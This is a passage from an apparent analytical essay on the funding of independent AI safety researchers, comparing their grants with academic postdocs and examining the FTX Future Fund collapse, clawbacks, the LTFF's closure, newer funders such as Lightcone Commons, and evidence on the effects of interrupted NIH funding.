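The 70% rule would give someone who could earn $180,000 outside academia a grant of $126,000 a year, compared with a postdoc salary of $70,000. One unfunded month after every six funded ones would cut the grant to an average of $108,000 a year. If self-employed people need 20 to 40% more than employees to be as well off, as Oliver Habryka of the LTFF estimated, that would be worth a salary of about $77,000 to $90,000, which is still more than the postdoc's.

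In practice, many grants are smaller. Logan Smith's two years of LTFF support came to $80,000 a year, which by the same calculation is equivalent to a salary of $57,000 to $67,000, even with no gaps in funding. A computing postdoc with health insurance is slightly better off.

A grantee's other job options matter as much as the grant. A strong programmer can leave for a very well-paid job even without a doctorate, which makes a grant less risky than a biology postdoc and limits how long the programmer will put up with six-month awards. People who came to the field from other subjects have less to fall back on. NCSES puts the median non-academic salary for doctorates outside science and engineering, including the humanities, at about $96,000, barely half the figure for computing. A philosopher's position on an AI safety grant may be much closer to a typical postdoc's than a programmer's is.

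Even in computing, moving into industry is easier in some years than in others. NCSES's *Postgraduation trends* reports that, among new computing PhDs staying in the United States who had committed to non-postdoc jobs, the share going to industry fell from 73.7% in 2022 to 65.4% in 2024.

### Visas and funders

The postdoc's clearest advantage is access to visas. Ginther and Rosenbloom note that American universities face no cap on visas for foreign staff, and 58.3% of postdocs in 2024 held temporary visas. A foreign independent researcher who wants to live near the main AI safety offices in California cannot get a visa this way. But a foreign postdoc who would rather work for a company may stay at the university because it can sponsor them, which lengthens the postdoc for a reason other than a shortage of research jobs.

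Postdocs have many possible employers, but much of the money comes from the US government. More than half of the laboratories in Azoulay and colleagues' sample relied on NIH alone. In 2025 the government ended or froze nearly $3 billion of NIH and National Science Foundation grants, affecting about 3,800 projects. By the middle of the year, new competitive NIH awards were more than 40% below the previous year's level. Spending largely caught up by the end of the year, although NIH made about 3,500 fewer grants than usual. Postdocs are therefore exposed to the same kind of shock as grantees, although a charitable fund can close altogether, which is very unlikely for an agency funded by Congress.

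### Whether the three conditions hold

A researcher is in a holding pattern only if they have received successive temporary awards, want a long-term post, and are waiting longer for one because such posts are scarce.

Postdocs easily meet the requirement of successive awards, averaging 4.5 years in biomedicine. Chains of grants in AI safety exist but are harder to find. About one in ten of the people named in the LTFF's payout reports had two or more awards for research or study. The true share could be higher, but the records so far don't show that stays of four or five years are normal.

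People in both groups generally want a lasting post. Azoulay and colleagues' respondents remembered being much more interested in academia before the cuts, and nearly all of the 16 fellows who answered MATS's 2024 extension survey hoped to join an existing organisation. The one-in-five figure for postdocs is for professorships only, but Kahn and Ginther found that 72% of former postdocs were doing research of some kind ten years after the doctorate. Excluding the 14.7% in academic research jobs off the tenure track, about 57% had research posts that look reasonably lasting, many of them in industry. The National Research Council counts careers in companies and government as success, and by that standard most biomedical postdocs eventually move from temporary posts into a research job. A fair comparison with AI safety has to count jobs at companies too.

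There is much better evidence that a shortage of jobs prolongs postdocs than that it keeps grantees on short-term grants. Ginther and Rosenbloom report from the National Research Council's 1981 study that almost 40% of people who had earned chemistry and physics doctorates in 1972 said they had extended a postdoc for lack of other employment, as did nearly 30% in the biosciences. Only 16% of postdocs said they had started one because there was nothing else, so the shortage was more often a reason to extend a postdoc than to start one. Asking grantees the same two questions would cost little, and funders would learn a good deal from the answers.

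Between 2003 and 2005, the share of biomedical PhDs in tenured or tenure-track research posts ten years after the degree fell from near 30% to near 20%. If people had simply waited for a post, the average postdoc should have grown longer, but Kahn and Ginther did not find that it did. By then, many universities had introduced time limits on the advice of their national association, which suggested a maximum of six years. Other postdocs may have judged their chances poor and left for industry. Competition for permanent jobs can therefore be intense without people spending much longer in temporary ones, so a short average chain of grants among AI safety researchers would not prove that jobs were easy to get.

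Kahn and Ginther left out computing and other fields in which fewer than 60% of graduates take postdocs, because people in those fields tend to take one as a fallback when they dislike their job offers. Among computing graduates in the United States with definite plans, NCSES found that 22.3% took postdocs in 2009, 31.5% in 2010 after the financial crisis, and 22.2% by 2012. The rate rose again from 19.1% in 2023 to 25.1% in 2024, as the share of job-takers going to industry was falling. More postdoc funding could also explain these increases, but their timing suggests that some computer scientists use postdocs to wait out a bad job market. If AI safety grantees with similar skills behave in the same way, how long they stay on serial grants should depend heavily on how many companies are hiring.

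Biomedicine also shows what happens when funding for trainees grows faster than funding for posts. Congress roughly doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003. Professors hired more postdocs and universities admitted more doctoral students, but because a doctorate takes five or six years, the new graduates arrived as the growth was ending. Annual life-science doctorates rose from about 8,500 in 2004 to 12,000 in 2012, and the share of graduates with no definite job rose from 27.6% in 1998 to 37% in 2012, according to Ginther and Rosenbloom. An AI safety fellowship takes about three months, so a large donation can produce new job-seekers within a year. Unless employers opened posts about as quickly, the extra fellows would apply for the same grants.

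## What happened when funders disappeared

AI safety funding also rose and fell in 2022, but over nine months rather than the years it took at the NIH. In February the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, launched the Future Fund to support work on humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly up to $1 billion. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, according to *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023), a Reuters report that draws on archived copies of the fund's deleted website. The total had reached $160 million by 1 September, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022), a report for *Fortune*.

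Most of that money probably went to organisations. The average award in the June figures was about $504,000, nearly fourteen times the LTFF's average. Some of the largest awards had nothing to do with AI, such as $10 million for a start-up working on a universal COVID-19 vaccine. Howcroft found at least 20 researchers at well-known universities who had grants of more than $100,000 each, and one student with a grant believed that hundreds of others had between $10,000 and $50,000. Neither report gives separate figures for independent AI safety researchers.

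The totals may also count money that nobody received. For example, the Future Fund pledged $7.5 million to the website Our World in Data, but the website's trustees turned the money down after checking its source.

Five members of the Future Fund's team, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy (Howcroft dates their announcement to the 11th). They wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its commitments. They offered to answer grantees' questions, but only as private individuals.

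### Promised and paid

Korbinian Kettnaker had started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October. The Future Fund had awarded him $158,000 towards tuition of about £27,000 a year and a stipend of £18,000. The money had not arrived by November, but he expected it in time for his first end-of-term bill. His college gave him until 31 January to find another source. He found none, asked the university to hold his place for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February.

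Kettnaker was a doctoral student, not an independent AI safety researcher, so his case can't show how independent researchers fared. His college let him stay until the end of January, and he had a place he could hope to return to. An independent researcher normally has neither kind of support. Still, his case shows that a long award gives no security until the money arrives. At those prices, $158,000 would have covered nearly three years. On paper he was much more secure than someone on a six-month LTFF grant, but anyone who already had the six months' money was better off.

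Larger recipients had the same problem with instalments. The investigative newsroom ProPublica received the first part of a $5 million grant from another Bankman-Fried foundation in February 2022 and was due the rest in April 2023 and April 2024. After the collapse, the foundation put both payments on hold. ProPublica's managers told staff they would pay for the work from other resources, which an individual usually can't do.

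Ryan Carey has proposed that funders support proven researchers for two to five years at a time. If the funder pays in instalments, a researcher on a five-year grant could lose the remaining payments if the funder collapses. If it pays everything on the first day, the researcher is protected against that collapse but may face a large tax bill, and the funder can no longer stop a grant that is going badly. A funder could avoid these problems by setting the whole sum aside with an independent charity that pays it out in stages.

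Steven Byrnes kept his old job until his first grant was final, and the Future Fund's collapse shows that a grant isn't final until it is paid. A programmer who resigned in October 2022 after hearing that the fund had approved her for a year's stipend, planning to start in December, would have had no job, no grant and no claim she could usefully enforce.

### Clawbacks

Grantees who had already been paid faced a different risk, called a clawback. The people running a bankruptcy collect what they can for the company's creditors, in this case mainly FTX's customers, and they can sometimes demand the return of money the company paid out before it failed.

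Howcroft describes the rule that most worried grantees, under which recipients may have to return payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy filing. For FTX that period began on 13 August 2022, so it would cover a stipend paid in September but not one paid in May. American law also allows creditors to recover some payments up to two years old, including money that an insolvent company gave away. The Future Fund was nine months old when it collapsed, so the two-year period covered everything it had paid.

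On 5 February 2023 FTX's new managers asked everyone who had received payments from the bankrupt companies to return them by the end of the month, and said they might sue those who refused. They did not mention the Future Fund, and FTX's representatives declined to tell Reuters whether the foundation was part of the bankruptcy. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, had heard from about a dozen recipients of $100,000 to $2 million. None had received a formal demand by April 2023, and many planned to wait. One American grantee was already trying to return more than $150,000.

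Felger thought it was unclear how hard FTX would pursue the smaller sums. FTX had two years from its bankruptcy filing to bring claims, so the uncertainty lasted until November 2024. There appears to be no public tally of how many individual grantees repaid money, or on what terms.

The threat of a clawback could shorten a researcher's runway (how many months she can work on the money she has) even if no demand ever came. A researcher who received $60,000 in September 2022 for a year's work, and had spent $10,000 by the time FTX failed, would have had enough left for ten months. If she set that money aside in case of a demand, she would have no runway. If she spent it and the demand came in 2024, she would owe $60,000 and have no money to repay it. Her grant would have ended more than a year before she could be sure of keeping the money.

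Some grantees also felt they should return the money even if the law didn't require it, because it might belong to defrauded customers. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's appeal to FTX grantees called this a "moral clawback risk" and argued that a donor could cover both this and the legal risk more cheaply than replacing the grants. For example, if there is a 20% chance that a researcher has to repay $50,000, replacing the grant would cost the donor $50,000, while a promise to cover any repayment would cost $10,000 on average.

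The same commenter warned that the guarantee could encourage lawsuits, because creditors have little reason to sue a graduate student with no assets but good reason to sue one whose debts a rich foundation has promised to pay. If the promise raised the chance of a claim from 20% to 60%, the average cost would be $30,000, still less than a new grant, though the money would go to FTX's creditors instead of research. Open Philanthropy's staff replied that they did not expect to offer such a guarantee, and encouraged people worried about repayment to apply for ordinary funding.

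### How the shock reached other funders

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it was the obvious place for FTX's grantees to go. In November 2022 it announced that it would raise its funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it would approve a grant. Its grantmakers applied the bar using general guidance, with no exact formula, on which requests to fund generously, examine carefully or reject. Open Philanthropy needed to rewrite that guidance.

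When one funder disappears, others have to reject more applicants even if their own budgets don't change. Suppose a funder can make 50 grants and has 80 good applicants. Then another donor goes bankrupt, and 40 people who had been counting on it apply too. If they are about as strong as the first 80 and the funder judges everyone alike, about 33 grants go to the original group and 17 to the newcomers. About 17 people in the original group therefore miss out on grants they would otherwise have received, though they had no connection to the bankrupt donor.

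Some grantees had preferred FTX money partly because it left donors such as Open Philanthropy with more for other work. Oliver Habryka, who ran Lightcone Infrastructure and helped manage the LTFF, gave this as one of his reasons in the discussion below the Future Fund team's resignation announcement. After the collapse, these organisations all needed the other donors again at the same time.

FTX was only one reason for the higher bar. Open Philanthropy's capital had fallen with the stock market over the previous year, partly because of a drop in the Meta shares that its main donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, still owned. Open Philanthropy also mentioned that the community it funded was growing and its rate of spending was rising.

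Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and community building while it worked out its new funding bar. It hoped the pause would last about a month. It still honoured existing commitments and made some urgent grants, especially small ones, that seemed well above any likely bar. It asked other people to wait, and expected to fund many of them within three months. A three-month delay is inconvenient for an organisation with reserves, but a researcher with eight weeks of money left would have run out before it ended.

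Readers of the announcement disagreed about how far the bar should rise. One pointed out that the Future Fund's team had already judged the abandoned projects, and suggested asking the team which grants it was most enthusiastic about. He also argued that talent and ideas were as plentiful as before, so with less money available, each extra dollar should do more good than usual. He added that a funder that expects its bar to fall again later should spend some of its future money now, when it can buy better work.

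Another reader replied that FTX's support did not prove a project was worth continuing. He thought some of these projects might never find another funder, and that paying for them for one to three years would be wasteful. He preferred exit grants of about three months to help people move on. With hindsight, the large amount of new money that EA Funds was expecting by 2026 favours the first argument, but Open Philanthropy could not have been sure in November 2022 that such money would come.

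### Help for stranded grantees

Soon afterwards, Open Philanthropy invited applications from anyone in its fields whose FTX money had not arrived, who wanted to set the money aside for creditors, or who had lost out indirectly, for instance because a grantee had planned to pass some of the money on to them. According to one applicant, the form's instructions were to attach whatever they had sent to the Future Fund and not to write anything new.

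Its staff would hold these applications to the same rising bar as any others, and warned that they might reject a sizeable fraction. They also planned to consider the benefits of stability and continuity. This was unusual because a funder judging a new application normally considers only what the money will achieve, not what would be lost if the work stopped. Applicants without an urgent deadline could expect an answer within six weeks, or later if they fell close to the bar.

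Open Philanthropy later reported that it had given $753,162 to individuals for career transitions under this programme. The figure excludes grants to organisations and other recipients, which were listed elsewhere, so it cannot be compared with the $160 million that the Future Fund had awarded. Open Philanthropy did not give the number of recipients with it. The money would have supported about 20 people at the LTFF's average of $37,000, or about 50 people on three-month exit grants of $5,000 a month.

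It is unclear from the label "career transition" where these people went. Funders in this field also use it for people moving into AI safety from other work, so some of the recipients may have been starting research and others leaving it.

### The shortage at the LTFF

The LTFF had raised its bar for funding by the end of 2022 because donors were giving less to projects concerned with the long-term future. Its managers applied the new bar to the scores they had given earlier applications and found that it would have excluded 28% of the grants they had made that year.

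The fund spent about $1 million a month in March, April and May 2023, and on 3 July it had $992,870.53 in reserve, enough for one more month at that rate. Because of this shortage, it held back roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its funding bar. The managers hoped to make several of those grants once they had raised more money, and were seeking at least $10 million for the coming year.

Of every 100 applications that the fund would have approved in the first half of 2022, about 72 would have cleared the new bar, and about 43 of those would also have avoided the hold, assuming that the 2023 applications varied in quality about as much as the 2022 ones. So someone who reapplied in mid-2023 with work as good as the year before could easily have been refused or left waiting, mostly for reasons unrelated to its quality.

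Open Philanthropy had supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022, and the fund wanted to depend on it less. As a transitional measure, Open Philanthropy agreed to give $2 for every $1 that small donors gave over the next six months, up to $3.5 million. Even if small donors had given the $1.75 million needed to receive the full match, the total would have covered only about half of the fund's target.

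Other money arrived that year. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* advertised a new round, funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, with applications that would take an hour or two to write. In the second half of the year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) ran a round that came to $21.29 million, more than it had estimated, including $9.62 million through Lightspeed. Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute funded the round. Substantial funding was therefore available again within about a year of the collapse, but too late for a researcher whose savings ran out in March 2023.

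### Fewer dollars or more applicants

Applications to the LTFF rose 30%, from an average of 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. If the budget and the mix of quality had stayed the same, this increase would have forced the fund to turn away about 23% of the people it would previously have supported. The two cuts of 2023 removed about 57%, so scarcer money must account for much of the rest.

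The fund paid out about $760,000 a month on average over the 16 months to April 2023. In the spring of 2023 it was spending about a third more than that, even with a higher bar for grants. It ran short because donations no longer covered its spending, which the extra applications had helped push up.

The two causes also overlap. Some of the 21 extra applications a month must have come from people who would otherwise have applied to the Future Fund, though the LTFF didn't publish how many. But applications had already doubled from 35 a month in late 2021, mostly while FTX was giving money freely. The field's growth would have strained the LTFF eventually, and the FTX collapse made it happen sooner.

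Comparing the number of researchers before and after the collapse would show whether people left, but the best-known count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, leaves out almost everyone who lives on a grant.

Application numbers are a poor guide to how many researchers there are, since they can rise while the number of researchers falls. If 100 researchers each apply to a fund once a year, it gets 100 applications. If 20 of them quit and the other 80 apply an average of 1.5 times a year because their other funders have gone, it gets 120.

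A better test would use the Future Fund's own list of grants, which survives in archived copies. Someone could pick out the individual grantees, check on LinkedIn where each was working in early 2022 and in 2024, and compare them with people who won LTFF grants in the same months and were paid. Quick moves into lasting research jobs would be evidence against the third condition of a holding pattern, a scarcity of posts, while moves into ordinary software jobs or smaller grants would be evidence for it. Nobody seems to have done this, so we have learned little about the job market behind the grants from the largest funding shock in the field's history.

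### A planned closure

The LTFF's managers chose to close it in 2026, which makes its end a useful contrast with FTX.

| | Future Fund, 2022 | LTFF, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Awards made | $160 million in its first seven months | Just under $35 million in nine years |
| Cause of the end | Its donor went bankrupt | Its managers moved to other work |
| Money left for applicants | None that the team could pay out | About $3.7 million |
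| Live applications | Nobody left to decide them | Still under consideration, and shared with other funders if the applicant agreed |
| Effect on money already paid | Possible clawback | None |

Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, gives several reasons for closing it in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Few other funders made grants in AI safety when the LTFF started in 2017, but by 2026 several ran large programmes, including grants for people changing careers. He and the other managers also thought they had more valuable things to do. Parikh doubted that full-time grantmakers develop the deep knowledge of research and organisations that good decisions need, so the fund had relied on people who worked in the field and made grants part-time.

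His last reason directly affects independent researchers. Many of the grants that excited him most, including some to individuals, to companies and to work close to politics, created legal trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and he noticed that he was adjusting what he would consider to suit the charity. He calls its caution reasonable and says its staff are working on smoother procedures for the new fund. Still, grants to individuals, which independent researchers depend on, are among the more awkward ones for a charity to make, and this gives every funder a small reason to prefer organisations.

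The managers decided to spend about three-quarters of the balance, roughly $2.8 million, on existing applicants and other projects within the fund's scope. About $2 million of that was to go through Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new platform, which would leave around $0.8 million for the LTFF's ordinary process. At the fund's average grant size, the full $2.8 million would pay for about 65 more grants. The managers gave the rest of the balance, about $0.9 million, to the Transformative AI Fund, the successor at EA Funds.

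One commenter thought this was a good arrangement but expected conflicts of interest, because the field is so small that many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. Lightcone had waived its fees on the LTFF's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict, but the commenter thought the fees were the smaller issue.

### The Transformative AI Fund

Parikh wanted the new fund to have a different name because he thought the LTFF's record came from the judgement of particular people, and the new team had not yet earned the right to claim it. Grantees' reputations were also tied to those people. If a researcher spent three years convincing the LTFF's managers that her work was good, the new team still has to assess her more or less from scratch, though it may hear about her from Parikh, who will advise the new fund.

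EA Funds designed the Transformative AI Fund to address a shortage of organisations that could use the philanthropic money it expects. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what philanthropists intend to spend. It thinks fellowships, courses and study grants already do a lot to find and train people, but that there is much less help for people starting organisations. Grants will typically be below $150,000 and rarely above $300,000, and the fund doesn't expect to make any above about $1 million.

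If the fund's diagnosis is right, it could do more for people like Ben, the invented job-seeker, than another year's stipend would. A new organisation that hires four researchers creates four posts, and only new posts shorten the queue for jobs. But most new organisations stay small or fail, and EA Funds itself expects most of its grants to achieve little, with a few big successes making up for the rest. Any jobs will also take a year or two to appear.

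The outlook is worse for someone like Ana, who wants to keep working alone. Individuals may apply, but the fund hopes to be the first place people go when starting something new, and a fourth year on the same research agenda doesn't fit that aim. At the LTFF's average grant size, its seed money would pay for only about 21 grants, while the LTFF made 263 in the year to March 2023. The fund is trying to raise several times its seed grant. It has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and is hiring a second grantmaker, so it may eventually answer applicants faster than the LTFF's part-time managers could.

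### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons is a platform where several donors decide together which projects to fund. It recruits evaluators, who each rank applications in the order they would fund them. Donors then rank the evaluators whose judgement they trust, or rank projects directly, and software calculates who pays for what. If one donor wants to give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 in proportion to their total giving, and the second donor pays the last $50,000 alone. No donor or evaluator can veto a grant that somebody else wants to make.

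That suits researchers with unusual ideas, because one enthusiastic evaluator with enough money to direct may be all they need. But the fees favour larger grants. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, so they get $1,000 for a $50,000 stipend and $10,000 for a $500,000 grant to an organisation, though checking the individual may take nearly as long.

Individuals do not need to set up a charity. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, staff decide whether a person's work counts as charitable and, if it does, provide fiscal sponsorship, meaning an existing charity receives the money on the person's behalf. Applicants can live almost anywhere, though the platform says it probably can't send money to Russia or India.

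The first round closed to applications on 23 August 2026, and the platform planned to announce its recommendations by 23 October. By November, Lightcone Commons had announced that the grants were decided and had published a report on them. Habryka had expected the round to distribute at least $15 million, which is more than the LTFF paid out in the sixteen months to April 2023, but individuals compete for the money with organisations and companies in many fields.

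The timetable makes renewals harder to plan. Recommendations come about two months after each round closes, and successful applicants should receive the money within another month. So someone who applies just before a deadline waits about three months for the money, and someone who applies just after it waits about six.

A researcher whose LTFF grant ends on 31 January 2027 would have to apply for the next one by around 23 November to get a decision in January. She would then hear around 23 January and have the money by late February, leaving a gap of about three weeks. If she applied on 5 December instead, she would hear in late April and have the money in late May, leaving a gap of nearly four months. On a six-month grant, she would have to apply for the next one almost as soon as the first began, before she had any results to show.

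Habryka's remedy is the direct grant. A donor gives a trusted person a budget for small grants that can be made without waiting for the round. If that person gives a researcher $10,000 and the next round then awards her $50,000, the first $10,000 of the award goes back into the budget and she receives the remaining $40,000. If the round awards her nothing, she keeps the $10,000 and the budget shrinks. Donors limited these grants in the first round. In later rounds, Habryka wants most successful applicants to get at least part of their money within a week or two of applying, which would close most of the gap in the example.

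### A few donors behind many funds

The first-round donor list that Habryka published before the round closed shows how much still depends on a few people.

| Donor | Planned contribution | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million | 41% |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million | 21% |
| Two anonymous donors | At least $5 million | 21% |
| LTFF | About $2 million | 8% |
| ARM Fund | About $2 million | 8% |
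| Two named individuals | About $0.3 million | 1% |

Tallinn's $10 million was conditional on other donors giving at least $10 million. They offered about $14.3 million, which met the condition, but any donor could withdraw before locking in an amount. If Moskovitz had withdrawn his $5 million, the other donors' total would have fallen to about $9.3 million, putting Tallinn's contribution in doubt as well. Together, the two contributions came to $15 million, more than 60% of the round. The LTFF's $2 million came from a fund that was spending its last money, so later rounds will need another source for that funding.

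Moskovitz's money also reaches the field through Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has distributed over a billion dollars of it and provided nearly half of the LTFF's budget in 2022. A researcher who had one grant from the LTFF and the next from Open Philanthropy would therefore have depended largely on the same donor for both.

Applying to several funders protects a researcher less than it seems to, because one shock can hit them all. Suppose she applies to three, each has a 50% chance of saying yes, and their decisions are independent. She then has an 87.5% chance of at least one grant. If a shock cuts each funder's chance to 20%, her overall chance falls to about 49%. Three applications are still much better than one, but they protect her mainly against one reviewer's bad opinion of her work and much less against a bad year for every donor, which Byrnes thought unlikely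 in August 2022.

The next funding shock could be worse for grantees than the collapse of FTX. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange, so its failure destroyed grants without directly damaging the AI companies, where stranded researchers could still apply for jobs. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted quoted an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. Such a crash could cut grants and company jobs at the same time, since Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have a lot of their wealth tied to AI, and the expected wave of new money comes largely from AI companies' employees. Another person he consulted thought this might not matter so much, because funding would be worth far less in such a world.

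Government funding doesn't depend on one donor's fortune, although companies increasingly contribute to the same programmes. The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs, has raised £27 million for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI received more than 800 applications for the first round from 466 institutions in 42 countries, invited 101 full proposals and announced 60 grantees, a success rate of roughly one in thirteen. The money mostly goes to people who already have institutional backing.

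## What studies of interrupted funding show about continuity

Government grants also stop and start. American universities keep monthly records of whom each federal grant pays, and economists have used them to study what happens when the money comes late.

Continuity in research covers three measurable things: whether people stay, whether a line of work goes on, and which projects people start. One can suffer without the others. A researcher might live on savings through a three-month funding gap and carry on as before, while another might never have a gap but spend five years on projects chosen because they finish quickly.

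Nobody seems to have compared independent AI safety researchers who had a funding gap with similar researchers who did not. The LTFF's tables show gaps of around six months between some people's grants, but not what those people did in the meantime. The nearest evidence comes from American universities, mostly from biomedical laboratories, which have staff and equipment that an independent researcher working on a laptop does not.

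### Late renewals

The standard grant for an American biomedical laboratory is NIH's R01, which runs for four or five years before the professor has to renew it. Sometimes NIH approves the renewal but the new money starts late, for example because Congress has not yet passed a budget. *Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) compared laboratories whose money started more than 30 days late with laboratories that had no such gap, using spending data from 31 universities. Professors with a single R01 had 356 renewals, 72 of them late. Professors with several had 693, 165 of them late. The longest gap was more than 300 days.

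Every laboratory in the comparison eventually won its renewal, so those with late renewals were not simply the ones whose work NIH had judged inadequate. The delays still may not have been random, because NIH may fund the projects it prefers first. Tham thinks this matters less for the spending results than for the publication results, because spending depends mainly on the money available.

Among professors with a single R01, those with a funding gap spent 52% less than those without one over the period from three months before the old grant expired to a year after. In the worst month, they spent 96% less. In the month after expiry, they had 87% fewer people on the payroll of their grants. Their spending took about nine months to catch up. Professors with several R01s kept their spending steady through the gap, but paid 22% fewer people in the month after expiry.

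A year after a grant expired, postgraduate researchers (the category that covers postdocs) from single-grant laboratories with a funding gap were still 13 percentage points less likely to be on any grant than their counterparts elsewhere. This figure accounts for moves to another grant, but some of these researchers may have taken teaching posts. A university administrator told Tham that it was easier to get internal money for essentials such as live animals than for salaries. The administrator added that graduate students could find a new mentor or teach, while postdocs would have to find a new job.

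Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, matched university records to earnings and tax data to track laboratory staff after funding gaps. Among staff of laboratories with a single R01, a gap of more than 30 days raised the probability of not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40%, which implies a rise from about 7.5% to about 10.5%. Using the 2020 census, they estimated that about half of these additional people had left the country permanently. The chance that these people published in a given year fell by about 90%. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued, and trainees lost the most. In laboratories with several grants, a gap had no such effect.

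The economists compared how each group's outcomes changed, which removes the effect of any fixed differences between the two sets of laboratories. A laboratory that was already in decline when its renewal came up could still distort the result. Even so, a delay of a few months in funding that eventually arrived was enough to end some research careers, though about 97 in every 100 staff were no more likely to be without a US job than they would have been otherwise.

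### What a solo researcher has to lose

An independent researcher is in much the same position as a postdoc in a single-grant laboratory, whose pay stops when the grant does, but is worse off in some ways. Professors usually apply to renew an R01 one to two years before it ends, which is impossible on a six-month grant. They can also ask NIH to let them start spending a new grant up to 90 days before its official start, and their universities sometimes cover part of a funding gap.

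On the other hand, a solo researcher has much less to shut down when funding lapses. The median laboratory with one R01 spent $17,100 a month, including $13,900 on staff, and a professor who lets a trained team go may need months to hire another. A theorist with savings can keep working. Someone who runs experiments on language models loses the computing budget along with the stipend, but can start again fairly quickly when both return.

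Two of Tham and colleagues' measures, emigration and earnings, would behave differently in AI safety. Many of the people who left the United States were probably foreign trainees whose right to stay depended on their jobs, and an independent researcher living in their own country would not have that reason to move. Earnings in tax records could rise even when the field loses a researcher, because a programmer on 70% of industry pay who gives up after a funding gap and joins a software company would earn more.

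### Whether the work goes on

The evidence on papers is less alarming. Tham examined a much larger set of renewals, more than 22,000, and found no detectable change in the professors' publications or citations, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out harm. Scientists can spend an unfunded month writing, universities may replace some of the missing money, and papers take so long to appear that the effect of a short disruption may be spread over several years of output.

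Only some of these findings apply to independent researchers. They can keep writing through a funding gap if they have savings, but they have no university to help them. More importantly, a professor can keep publishing after losing the postdoc who knew a particular technique, so a laboratory's publication record can look continuous while its staff changes completely. When an independent researcher leaves, the line of work usually stops unless someone else picks it up.

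A funder's practices affect how many of its grantees have funding gaps. In fiscal year 1996, two government shutdowns delayed paperwork and review meetings across NIH. More than 40% of renewals came late at the National Cancer Institute, compared with just over 10% at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. Agencies also delay some renewals deliberately, in case better projects turn up later in the year. Tham warns that the harm from interrupting a project can outweigh the benefit of waiting, especially if the agency measures quality poorly. The LTFF faced the same choice in 2023, when it put on hold the weaker applications that had cleared its funding bar.

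### The terminations of 2025

When the US government cancelled research grants in 2025, many scientists lost funding they already had, rather than waiting for funding they expected. According to *The ship is going down and we are powerless*, a survey of researchers in NIH training programmes, agencies had previously terminated grants mostly for misconduct and other serious violations. The survey was part of a larger project on sexual harassment, which NIH also terminated.

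Oliveira et al. (2026), in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups*, examined 2,291 cancelled NIH grants and found that early-career scientists were hit harder, but they say their data cannot determine the downstream effects. Minority scientists also lost disproportionately many grants, according to a survey answered by 941 of 1,918 affected investigators and summarised in CIDRAP's *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest*. A simple comparison between people who lost grants and people who kept them would therefore mix the effect of the loss with differences in who they were and what they studied.

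Other surveys asked laboratories how they had responded. Chemistry World's *US researchers are advising students not to enter academia* reports on a poll of 367 NIH grantees in Massachusetts. Most had delayed hiring, a third had laid off workers, and more than one in six had lost researchers to institutions abroad. Cummings (2026), in *Survey*, describes a national poll of nearly 1,000 NIH-funded researchers by the news site STAT, in which more than a quarter had laid off staff and 40% had cancelled planned projects.

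The 40% is one of the few figures on what happens to lines of work, but it has no comparison group, and laboratories abandon some plans in any year. The respondents may also not be representative. The Boston Globe (2026), which ran the Massachusetts poll with a polling firm, contacted nearly 4,000 scientists, and about nine in ten did not complete it. The Globe also describes John Quackenbush, a researcher at Harvard's school of public health, who was moving his laboratory to Texas because of the cuts. Such a move is a loss to Massachusetts, but the research may well continue.

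The closest match to an independent researcher's stipend is the F31, which NIH awards to individual doctoral students. *Patterns and implications of 2025 NIH-F31 grant terminations* (Jaramillo and Harkness, 2026) describes how freezes, appeals and reinstatements kept changing the status of these awards, so students did not know for months whether they still had funding. FTX's grantees faced similar uncertainty while they waited to hear about clawbacks. But a doctoral student still has a supervisor and a department. The analysis also covers which awards NIH cancelled and where, so it cannot show how many students gave up.

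Losing a grant in 2025 was probably worse than having one delayed in an ordinary year, because other posts disappeared at the same time. *Early career researcher responses to 2025 United States federal science funding disruptions* reports that the University of Pennsylvania froze hiring on 10 March and the University of California system had done so by 19 March. Tham and colleagues studied gaps that hit one laboratory while others were still hiring, so their estimate of 3 percentage points would probably be too low if a shock hit all AI safety donors at once.

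### How short awards change what people work on

A short award can affect research even without a gap in funding, for example when a researcher on a six-month grant has an idea that would need two years.

1. If decisions take 90 days, she has to reapply by the end of March to avoid a gap, with only three months of results to show.
2. Three months into the two-year idea, she would have half a tool or a proof with a hole in it. A reviewer can't easily tell that from the work of someone who is stuck.
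3. She can foresee all this in January, so she drops the idea or cuts it into pieces that each end in something she can publish.

Splitting a project into parts often does no harm, and early criticism may improve it. But some parts are worth little without the whole, such as the intermediate steps of a proof that fails at the end.

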